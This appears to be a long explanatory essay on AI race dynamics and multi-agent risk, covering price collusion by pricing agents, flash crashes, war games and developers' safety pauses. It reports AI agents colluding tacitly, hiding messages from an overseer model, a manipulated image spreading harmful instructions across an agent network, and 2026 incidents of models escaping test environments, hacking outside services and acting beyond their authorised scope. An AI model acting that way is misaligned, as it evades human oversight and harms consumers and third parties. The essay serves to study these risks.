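Even when negotiating is easy, private information can prevent a deal that would benefit both labs. Suppose lab B would gain 80 if lab A delayed a launch. The delay would cost A either 20 or 70, with equal odds, and only A knows which. In both cases, B would gain more than A would lose. If B offers 70, A always accepts and B keeps 10. If B offers 20, A accepts only half the time, but B then keeps 60, for an average of 30. B does better by offering 20, so half the time there is no deal.

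A faithful AI could make this worse, because A's negotiator would have a reason to claim that the delay cost 70 even when it cost 20. Shahidi and colleagues similarly expect shoppers' AI agents to withhold information to get better prices. Being able to prove its costs would help more than negotiating faster. A would offer proof whenever its costs were 70, so B could take silence to mean 20 and make an acceptable offer every time. But to prove its costs, A might have to show its plans to a competitor, which could cost it more than the deal was worth.

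The labs may also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Andrei and Garlappi (*The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, 2025) warn that bargaining over externalities works poorly when people are uncertain or disagree. A lab that thinks the danger is tiny sees little benefit in slowing down, so others would have to pay it to do so. Andrei and Garlappi propose payments that depend partly on outcomes everyone can observe. Such payments might work for pollution but not for extinction, which would leave nobody to collect them.

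Insecure property is a more serious obstacle. Krier concedes that people with political power can't credibly promise not to abuse it later, because nobody can enforce a contract against the government. The same is true between blocs of countries. The faster-growing bloc in the table could promise to leave the caring bloc alone, but once it held 86% of the wealth, nobody could make it keep that promise. If the caring bloc foresaw this, it might cut spending on its people to keep up, or attack while the two were still evenly matched. It might then be unable to afford spending on its people that would be easily affordable in peacetime.

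Krier suggests public records and automated audits as checks on those in power. These would make theft and corruption harder to hide and could help citizens whose government still depends on them. But they wouldn't stop a stronger power willing to take what it wanted openly.

Bargaining also does little for people with nothing to offer. Suppose a factory would gain $5 million by polluting the air of 10,000 poor residents. The residents could raise only $100 each, or $1 million in total, to stop it, but they wouldn't sell their clean air for less than $1,000 each, or $10 million in total. Even if bargaining is free, the factory will pollute if it starts with the right to do so, but not if the residents start with the right to clean air. Krier accepts that starting rights and wealth matter, and leaves democratic politics to set those rights.

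He also suggests giving poor people vouchers for AI negotiators. A good negotiator can help someone who has something to sell, but not someone who owns nothing and whose work nobody needs. Dividing the gains is difficult even when both parties have something to trade. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), which studies AI agents that write and carry out their own agreements, notes that it can be hard to know how to share the costs and rewards of joint work. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) cites evidence that negotiation between AI agents can produce systematically unequal results when no mechanism mediates between them.

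A company's AI could therefore serve its shareholders faithfully and strike excellent deals with other companies while people who own no shares lose everything. Krier doesn't claim that bargaining can handle catastrophic risks. He leaves it to the state to forbid actions such as releasing a deadly pathogen, because someone who intends to do that isn't looking for a deal.

### What each side has to assume

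Critch's story works only if AI drifts away from its owners' wishes unless they keep checking it, and if the checks are slow enough to decide which companies win. Boards and governments must also fail to agree on keeping those checks, even though their AI could warn them and help them negotiate. Christiano's and Shulman's arguments require AI that remains faithful when nobody is checking, including when it has bad news for its owners. Shulman's also requires that a few powerful governments be able to stop everyone else in time, and Kosoy's requires that AI become good at cooperation before its owners are locked into a conflict.

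None of them claimed that faithful AI would automatically be good at bargaining. Rohin Shah, who summarised Critch's post for an AI alignment newsletter, wrote that the story depends on failures of both coordination and intent alignment. He wrote that it would no longer seem very plausible if people fixed either one, and Critch agreed.

They still disagreed about what new researchers should work on. Critch expected companies to pay for work on faithfulness anyway, because they want AI that does what they ask, so he thought research on bargaining and shared governance would add more. Christiano thought research on faithfulness was the easiest way to reduce the sacrifices needed to preserve human values. Shulman doubted that technical work on cooperation between AI systems would help much, because capable, faithful AI could do that work itself. He thought the more important coordination problems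 would come earlier, among the people developing the AI.

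## What can go wrong when many AI agents deal with each other?

In 2021, Critch and his critics argued about AI systems that nobody had built. Researchers can now put real AI agents, meaning systems that act for someone with little supervision, into simulated markets, roads and wars. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible failures into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but choose actions that don't fit together. In conflict, agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. In collusion, agents cooperate when people need them to compete, as sellers in a market should.

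### Two rules of the road

Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination with two copies of the language model GPT-3.5. They trained one on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian rules, under which cars pull over to the left. A third model described each road scene to both in words. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

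Both drivers wanted to let the ambulance through, and either rule works if everyone follows it. The researchers created the clash by training the models on different rules, so the test doesn't measure how often such clashes would happen in practice. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication between agents to solve many problems of this kind, except when agents have only a split second to decide.

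### How pricing software learns not to compete

Collusion doesn't require communication. Suppose two shops sell the same product, and each earns $10 a day while both charge a high price. If one shop undercuts the other, it earns $18 that day. The other shop then charges low prices for three days, during which each earns $2 a day. The shop that cut its price first makes $24 over the four days, but would have made $40 by keeping its price high. If both shops expect this response, neither has a reason to cut its price.

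The idea that pricing software could learn to collude without help dates from about 2015, according to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026). In the best-known demonstration, in 2020, Calvano and colleagues tested pricing programs that used Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how much profit each choice will eventually bring. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). Q-learning counts later profits as well as immediate ones, so it gives a low score to a price cut that sets off a price war.

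This kind of cooperation can break down easily. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) shows that high prices are harder to sustain when one seller is less patient than the other. In the two-shop example, a shop would gain by undercutting the other if it valued each day's profit at less than about 54% of the previous day's.

Some evidence comes from real markets. Many German petrol stations began using pricing algorithms in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite research that found adopting the algorithms raised profit margins by 9% across all markets with competition, and by 28% in markets with two competing stations. They think the algorithms learned to collude, though the evidence comes from prices and margins.

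### Language models as sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer say they were the first to test whether language models would collude on prices without being told to. Their agents kept prices above the competitive level in a market where the sellers' products differed.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested a harder case in which two sellers offer identical products and the cheaper one gets every customer. Economic theory predicts that prices will fall almost to cost. With ordinary learning algorithms, they mostly did so, ending near cost in 25 of 28 pairings after ten million rounds.

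The prices that language models chose depended on how the researchers set them up. When two agents each chose a price every round after reading the full record of both sellers' prices, they kept prices well above cost. When each agent read only a summary of its own results and updated its pricing plan every 25 or 50 rounds, prices quickly fell to near cost.

Bichler and colleagues changed the features separately to find out which difference mattered, running each version five times in a market with differing products. Prices stayed high when the prompt asked for a range of prices with probabilities instead of a single price. Hiding the rival's price or summarising the history lowered prices the most, although individual runs varied widely.

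The agents' written notes fit this result. When agents could see the full history and the rival's prices, 96% to 99% of the notes discussed the rival, for example how to avoid a price war. When agents could see neither, only 3% to 6% of the notes did. But Bichler and colleagues warn that a model's notes may not reflect how it chose its price.

An agent that sees its rival's prices can adapt quickly. In one run, a language model faced an opponent that raised its price after each sale and lowered it after each round without one. From the third round, the model matched the opponent's price, so they split the customers and the opponent kept raising its price. Both reached the maximum price in round 21 and stayed there. But against a learning algorithm that kept its price slightly below the model's, the model stopped charging high prices after about 200 rounds. By round 300, the algorithm had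 earned 71% of the two sellers' combined profit.

Firms have a reason to adopt these agents even if the agents never raise prices. Agents given only their own results earned 71% to 72% of combined profits against four ordinary learning algorithms, mostly by undercutting them. But as more firms adopt language models, the models will increasingly compete with each other. A regulator that checked only a firm's choice of model and its instructions could miss what made collusion likely, because that also depends heavily on what information the agent is given.

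Agents can also collude by staying out of each other's markets. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which language models ran firms that could make several products. The firms divided the products among themselves without communicating directly.

### Keeping fish in the lake

When agents share a resource, people want them all to limit what they take. Suppose five agents fish a lake that can hold 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave doubles by the next month. If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, the fish last forever. If one takes 20, the stock drops to 80 tonnes in the second month and 40 in the third, when the agents catch everything that is left. The greedy agent ends up with about 53 tonnes, less than it would have caught in six months by taking 10 a month. But an agent that expects the others to be greedy gains little from taking less, because they will catch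 the fish it leaves.

In 2024, Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models on problems like this, involving fishing, grazing and pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource going in only 54% of cases, according to Hammond and colleagues. They add that when one agent starts taking too much in such games, others often take more too.

More capable models should be better at calculating how much they can safely take. That is enough to restrain an agent when taking too much would hurt it too, as it would the boat over six months. But when an agent gains from taking too much, as in the last month before the lake closes for good, it needs another reason to hold back.

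Training also affects how well agents cooperate. In another 2024 experiment, Vallinder and Hughes had groups of agents repeatedly choose between helping each other and keeping resources for themselves. Later generations could inherit successful strategies. Agents using Anthropic's Claude cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. Those using OpenAI's GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, while those using Google's Gemini were often below 60%. Hammond and colleagues describe these models as similarly capable, so they attribute the gap to differences in disposition. Both experiments used models much weaker than those available in late 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to how today's agents behave.

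### When machines react to machines

Fishing fleets have months to notice that fish stocks are falling, but financial markets can get into trouble within minutes. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices were already down more than 4% for the day when they suddenly fell another 5% to 6%, then recovered almost as quickly. The SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, written jointly by staff of the US securities and futures regulators, is the official account of this event, now known as the Flash Crash.

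At 2:32 p.m., a fund manager began selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its software sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell rapidly. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that these firms built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44.

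There were few other buyers, so the high-frequency programs sold many contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, which made the fund's software sell faster. Suppose the programs doubled the volume from 50,000 to 100,000 contracts a minute just by trading with each other. Software following the 9% rule would then sell 9,000 contracts a minute instead of 4,500, even though there were no new buyers. The exchange eventually paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover.

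Hammond and colleagues put the loss at about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. They also cite later research that concluded high-frequency trading made the crash worse but didn't cause it.

Very simple programs can create a similar loop. In 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon kept responding to each other's prices until both had listed a biology textbook at $24 million. If each round of responses raised the price by 25%, a $35 book would pass $24 million after 61 rounds.

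Part 2 of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* imagines war and the whole economy moving at this kind of speed. Critch describes a "flash war" between automated warning systems. In another version, people monitor the system but have public orders to launch an all-out retaliation if it reports an attack, so everyone still dies when it malfunctions.

Putting people in charge helps only if they have the time and authority to question the machine. In Iraq in 2003, an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it, but they trusted the system.

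Critch's "flash economy" story ends the same way as his Production Web stories, but much faster. A company releases free bargaining software, and people use it to build organisations that run entirely on code. By day 150, these organisations have deals with almost every major company. They win public support with free housing, building 100,000 houses a day by the end of the first year. In the second year, three of them begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory builds five more a day, so one factory would become about 60 million in ten days.

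For this to happen, software would have to outmanoeuvre every government within months, and robots would have to assemble a factory in six hours. Critch takes no position on how fast such a story could unfold, but he thinks self-copying factories are more likely with many competitors than with one dominant power, because competition favours whoever produces fastest.

### Why fight when a deal is cheaper?

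War is costly, so there is usually a settlement that both sides would prefer. Suppose states A and B both claim territory worth 100. A has a 60% chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 10. Fighting is therefore worth 50 to A and 30 to B. Both would do better with any deal that gave A between 50 and 70.

In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon argued that rational states may still go to war because they have private information or can't commit to keeping a deal. Hammond and colleagues apply both explanations to AI agents.

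Private information can block a peace deal, as it blocked the deal between two labs over a delayed launch. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that A has a secret weapon that raises its odds of winning to 80%. If A has the weapon, it will reject any offer below 70. B could avoid war for certain by offering 70 and keeping 30, but it gets more on average, 40, by offering 50 and accepting a one-in-four risk of war.

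AI might help a state prove its strength without revealing too much. Hammond and colleagues point out that an AI system could credibly commit to deleting private information, which people can't reliably do. An AI inspector could in principle confirm that a weapon existed, then erase everything it had learned about how the weapon worked. But AI could also help states bluff. Hammond and colleagues don't expect more capable AI to solve the problem by default, because states would still have an incentive to hide information.

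Even when both sides know everything, they may fight because one can't commit to a deal. Suppose A's chance of winning a war is about to rise from 60% to 90%. Fighting now is worth 30 to B. Once A is stronger, A can expect 80 from a war, so B can hope to keep at most 20 in a deal. Like the faster-growing bloc of countries in the earlier example, A can't credibly promise to leave B more, so B has a reason to attack now. Some historians explain Germany's role in starting the First World War this way, as a response to Russia's growing power. If AI suddenly shifted the balance of power, it would make this problem worse.

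Software that carried out agreements automatically could help states trust each other's promises, but it could also make their threats more believable. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to ensure nuclear retaliation even if an attack incapacitated its leaders. The harder such a system is to stop, the better it deters an attack, but the more dangerous a false alarm becomes. Rivals might also rush to lock in their threats first, leaving both committed to a fight neither wants.

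In a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, language models controlled eight simulated countries. All five models tested escalated conflicts to some extent, even from a neutral starting point and with peaceful options available. These results are a good reason not to let such models make military decisions, but they are weaker evidence about why AI agents would fight, because the experiment didn't separate private information from commitment problems as causes.

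### One mistake, many copies

The two drivers got in each other's way because they had learned different rules. Giving every agent the same model could prevent that, but then they might all make the same mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each miss 5% of serious flaws. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one flaw in 8,000. If they are copies of the same model, they might all miss the same flaws, and one in 20 would go undetected.

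Using models from different companies may not do much to prevent shared mistakes. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* cites a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. The overlap was greatest among the largest and most accurate models, which companies are most likely to use for important work.

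Shared weaknesses can also help attacks spread. Hammond and colleagues describe a simulated network of up to a million agents in which a single manipulated image made one agent follow harmful instructions and pass them on. The number of steps needed to compromise the whole network grew only logarithmically with its size. If the number of compromised agents doubled at each step, for example, the attack would reach a million agents in 20 steps.

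Because training advanced models is expensive, many agents will probably rely on the same few. A flaw in one widely used model could affect banks, power companies and government offices on the same day, even if they had never dealt with each other.

### From market crashes to catastrophe

None of the real incidents came close to a global catastrophe. Higher petrol prices cost drivers money, and share prices recovered from the Flash Crash almost as quickly as they had fallen. The exchange could halt trading, and buyers stepped in once prices were low enough. Two countries at war have no equivalent authority to pause the fighting, and a nuclear strike can't be reversed. The Flash Crash is therefore good evidence that automated reactions can get out of control, but the market's quick recovery is little reassurance about war.

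The laboratory games are harder to apply to the real world. They usually involve a few agents with a narrow task and nothing real at stake, and small changes in the setup can reverse the result. They can show that a failure is possible, but not how likely it would be among millions of different agents.

The experiments most relevant to catastrophe may be those testing whether AI agents could evade oversight together, since some safety plans rely on one AI system to monitor another. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 test in which researchers asked one language model to hide a message in ordinary text so that another model could read it but an equally capable overseer wouldn't notice. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, while the older GPT-2 never did. The models were following instructions, so the test measured their ability to communicate secretly, not whether they would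 choose to.

In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case in which a group of advanced AI agents had developed shared goals or abilities that posed an obvious risk. There is now more reason for concern. Gradient Institute reports that in 2026, AI agents that were supposed to work alone during training and testing at leading labs found each other and began working together without explicit instructions.

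## Does competition in fact make developers less careful?

The race models explain why rivals might cut corners, but they can't show that anyone does. Researchers have begun to test the idea on people and on language models. The leading developers have also published safety policies, which outsiders can compare with what the companies later did.

### People in a two-player race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) describes an online game in which pairs of people played rival companies. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a company forward one step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also earned more points immediately: 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival played safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if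 the rival played unsafe.

Each race lasted at least five rounds, then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which round would be the last. When the race ended, the company further ahead won 100 points, or the two split the points if they were level.

A winner who had played unsafe could suffer a setback and lose all its points. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback. Tied players faced the same risk, but a player who came second faced none. These rules give the following expected payoffs for a race of nine rounds, the average length.

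| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One always unsafe, one always safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 each | 61 each | 109 and 5 |
| **60%** | 59 each | 27 each | 49 and 5 |
| **90%** | 59 each | 7 each | 12 and 5 |

At the two higher levels, both players do much better if both stay safe. But against a rival that always plays safe, a single unsafe round is enough to win by half a step. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, one unsafe round in nine brings only a 10% chance of a setback and raises the expected payoff from 59 to 99.

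Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also predicted that people's general taste for risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, would affect how they played. Neither prediction held. The researchers later added the 10% group, which did behave differently from the other two. The paper's regressions suggest that this group took more risk, as one would expect, but a figure caption describes it as taking less.

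The researchers then looked for patterns they hadn't predicted, and the clearest was that people copied their rivals. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one. People who were behind also tended to choose unsafe development more than people who were ahead, which Fernández Domingos and Han attribute to a fear of falling behind.

That second pattern is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players in a pair had just played safe, players who were further ahead played unsafe less often, but this result was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. Among players who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the estimates linked being further ahead to more unsafe play. The copying effect is more robust, though it shrank and fell just short of statistical significance in an analysis that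 allowed some pairs to be riskier than others throughout.

The experiment also can't show that competition made people less careful, because every participant had a rival. Unsafe choices paid more in each round even without the prize, so people playing alone might have made many of them too. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the race models mostly concern a danger that one developer imposes on everybody, which should be harder to restrain.

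### The same race with language models

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the game with the same two-player rules (*Humans Are More Diverse*). The table compares seven models with the people in the earlier experiment.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| **GPT-5-nano** | 17% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 22% |
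| **Claude Opus 5** | 33% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 54% |
| **People** | 56% |
| **Three Gemini models** | 73% to 83% |

People varied far more than any single model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, and people showed all eleven. Claude Opus 5 always followed one of two patterns, both beginning with each side playing safe. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but about half its races fitted none of the eleven patterns.

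The models also differed in what best predicted their next move. For Claude Sonnet 5, as for people, it was the opponent's last move. For GPT-5-nano it was the gap between the two players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the maximum risk. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading, which resembles a fear of falling behind. But when the prompt described the company's executive as keen on risk, GPT-5-nano played unsafe less often when last (50%) than when leading (63%).

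It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran their full comprehension test on only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is small and wasn't among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17%. Its choices also changed with the story around the game. With identical payoffs, it never played unsafe in some versions and did so about a third of the time in others.

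Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory. The findings matter mainly for companies that might let AI agents make competitive decisions, since two companies in the same position could take very different risks just because they bought different models. The findings are poor evidence about how the people who run AI developers behave.

### Promises that depend on rivals

The developers' own policies are more direct evidence. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets out which safeguards the company must have before it releases a model with dangerous capabilities. It also lets OpenAI relax those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce that it is relaxing the requirements, and judge that doing so won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

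Such a clause can be defended on grounds other than market share, because strict safeguards on OpenAI's model protect fewer people if criminals can already get the same help from a rival's model. But every other developer can reason the same way, so one careless release could loosen standards across the industry.

Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when it removed a pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate (Semafor, 2026, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Under the new policy, Anthropic still delays a dangerous model if it has a significant lead over its competitors, until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe or until it loses that lead. It no longer promises to stop if it has no such lead.

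This is the clearest written evidence that rivalry affects caution, because the company's competitive position is part of the rule. But it doesn't show that Anthropic changed the policy to win. A developer with no interest in winning could reason that pausing alone removes only its own share of the danger while its rivals carry on, which is the hazard externality in Gan's model. A company may also blame its rivals when the real difficulty is something else, such as deciding which safeguards count as adequate.

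Inaction is harder to interpret. In 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked all AI labs to pause training for six months, and no lab did. Lawfare's explanation is that none of them could be confident the others would follow. That may be right, but a lab that thought the models of 2023 weren't very dangerous would have ignored the letter even if it had no competitors.

### Developers that stopped anyway

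In the summer of 2026, two leading developers stopped some of their training without an agreement that rivals would do the same. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training.

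According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped its most advanced models from running in research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned run on hold and, according to its later post *Path to Astra*, restarted it on 28 August. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and testing continued. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

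The hack was one reason. OpenAI also said it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI explained that a model at that level can invent and carry out new attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The framework requires safeguards during development for such a model, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow work on Astra until they were in place. The written commitment does seem to have slowed the company here, though not for long, since AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the warning.

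On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* and reports in other outlets put the pause at 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found.

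Outside reviewers had found further weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards it was using, but the reviewers hadn't checked the repairs.

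In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a release is better evidence of restraint than a short training pause, since rivals could use the delay to win customers. But OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up only an upgrade. Businesses would also have had good reason to avoid an agent that exceeded its instructions.

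Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks over the summer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, links the pause to two incidents the company had reported in late July, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

The US government caused some of that year's delays. Fortune (2026) reported in July that US export controls had led to the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A count of delayed models would therefore overstate how cautious the companies were on their own.

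### Would they have waited longer without rivals?

The pauses disprove the strongest version of the race argument, that no developer in a close race can stop, but not the version in the formal models. A racing lab in Gan's model still waits if waiting removes enough danger, and an escape that exposes weak security makes waiting more valuable. The summer pauses fit that description because they followed visible failures, lasted days or weeks, and ended once the company had fixed particular defects.

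OpenAI disputes part of this reading. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company presented its new measures as part of a wider tightening of standards as its models improved, not simply as a reaction to the hack. Even so, the hack exposed gaps. Before July, OpenAI hadn't applied its monitoring to every training run in which models used tools. Rivalry may explain why, since monitoring takes computing power and time. But a company with no rivals could also have misjudged where the danger was.

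Anthropic's most recent delay is a bigger challenge to the race argument. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had moved the start of its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. He said the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents", according to the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company used the time to move staff to security work and to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

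Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models. In an essay quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei explained that the company's classifiers for detecting misuse weren't yet good enough for more capable models. The company had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing.

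Anthropic's February policy called for a delay if the company thought it had a lead, but no pledge required one if it lacked a lead. Amodei also had a political aim. His essay proposed legislation to slow the whole industry, and a company that wants a law passed has a reason to show that the law is workable. Anthropic had listed on the Nasdaq earlier that month, and its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors didn't punish the delay at once, but one morning's trading is weak evidence of what it will eventually cost.

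Another measure in the same essay comes closer to isolating the effect of rivalry. Amodei wanted developers to wait before using a new model to help build its successors, so that AI couldn't speed up its own development without limit. He recommended waiting 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic itself adopted a wait of 14 days.

The same person, judging the same danger at the same time, chose a much shorter wait for his own company than he wanted a general rule to require. Race models predict this gap between what a lab will do alone and what it would accept if every lab had to do it. The gap could have other explanations, since Anthropic described the shorter period as an experiment that it might extend, and people who propose laws often ask for more than they expect to get. The comparison is still more informative than a pause considered on its own, because it shows what the company thought appropriate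 without the disadvantage of acting alone.

Amodei thinks competition can make developers either less careful or more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a commercial race to the bottom "very real", and said Anthropic had several times given up revenue or much of its lead to stay true to its mission. He also described a "race to the top". When a candidate joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asked them to give that reason to the companies they had turned down. He wrote that after a few such conversations, those companies became much more interested in the practice.

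This could work for practices that job candidates can see and care about. It probably works less well for a test that a company quietly shortens before a launch. Amodei also has an interest in describing his company as a good influence. Competing developers have given similar accounts of why they need to be at the frontier, and outsiders can rarely check what each would have done otherwise.

Better evidence would come from decisions that differ only in the competition the developer faced. Researchers could compare how long a developer tests its models when a rival is about to launch and when none is, or read the internal messages in which managers explain why they cut a test short. Investigators of the Uber crash had enough access to learn why engineers had switched off the emergency brake. Apart from a few reviews by invited evaluators, nobody outside the AI companies has had that kind of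 access.

### What experts and graders think

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The survey ran over three rounds in late 2025.

The experts rated competitive dynamics 3.49 out of 5 for severity, tied for the highest score with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual, and about a 7% chance with practical and cost-effective precautions. That was one of the largest reductions for any risk, so the experts seem to think the problem is serious but treatable.

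A "catastrophe" here could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, a far lower bar than extinction. Experts scored only the risks they knew about. When all the experts picked their three greatest worries from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the five chosen most often.

The survey also can't settle whether competition makes developers careless, because the effect was built into the question. Saeri and colleagues defined competitive dynamics as a race that increases the risk of developers releasing unsafe systems, so an expert who doubted this effect could only express the doubt by giving a low score. The results show how many informed people find the argument convincing, and many of them had presumably read the same models and essays.

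Comparisons between companies avoid this problem, but they don't isolate the effect of competition. In its AI Safety Index of December 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers Z.ai and DeepSeek each received a D, and Alibaba a D−. All eight compete in roughly the same market, so competition alone can't explain why some did better than others, and leadership, money and national rules must matter too.

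The lower grades went mostly to companies that were behind. This is consistent with trailing developers cutting more corners, as weaker teams do in Armstrong and colleagues' model when each team knows only its own capability. But trailing companies may also have fewer safety staff. And the index relies heavily on what companies publish, so a developer that did careful work without publishing it would get a poor grade.

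### Rivals that kept flying safely

Fierce rivals in aviation mostly haven't competed by cutting safety. Will Hunt's *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), a study for the University of California, Berkeley, used interviews with people across the industry to examine whether competition was pushing companies to adopt AI recklessly. It found little evidence of a race to the bottom and some evidence of a long, slow race to the top. Companies had been reluctant to use AI for tasks on which lives depend, partly because it is hard to certify software whose behaviour is difficult to predict.

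US airline deregulation offers a rough test of how competition affects safety. In 1978, the government began to let airlines choose their own routes and fares, but kept safety rules in force. The airlines competed much harder after that, and the rate of fatal accidents kept falling. Better technology explains some of the improvement, so competition may still have made flying less safe than it would otherwise have been. Even so, the example shows that more competition needn't make an industry more dangerous if safety rules stay in force.

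Aviation also shows what can happen when oversight weakens. Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure from Airbus's new A320neo. It wanted to spare airlines the expense of training pilots in a simulator, and left a new flight-control feature out of the pilots' manual. The US regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

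Several of the conditions that protect air passengers are missing in AI. An airliner can't carry passengers until a regulator has certified its design, but AI developers need no comparable licence to train a model. The US government held back some models in the summer of 2026, but Fortune described a process with few rules and little transparency. Independent investigators examine plane crashes and publish their findings. AI companies sometimes invite reviewers in when their systems fail, but they still do most of the investigating themselves.

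Air passengers also bear much of the risk themselves, so an airline that seems dangerous loses customers. But the people harmed by a dangerous AI system may never have bought anything from its developer. AI systems can also do harm before they are released, as when OpenAI's models attacked other companies during testing, whereas an aircraft can't hurt anyone while it is still being designed.

The greatest difference between aviation and AI may be how engineers learn what is safe. Aircraft engineers can bend a wing until it breaks and build the next one with a known safety margin. AI developers cannot run an equivalent test to learn how a more capable model will behave when it has the chance to escape control. Aircraft makers also learned from decades of accidents, because the rest of the industry survived each one and could fix the cause. AI developers can learn the same way from incidents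 like the Hugging Face hack, but not from a catastrophe that leaves nobody to investigate it.

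## When would competing firms slow down on their own?

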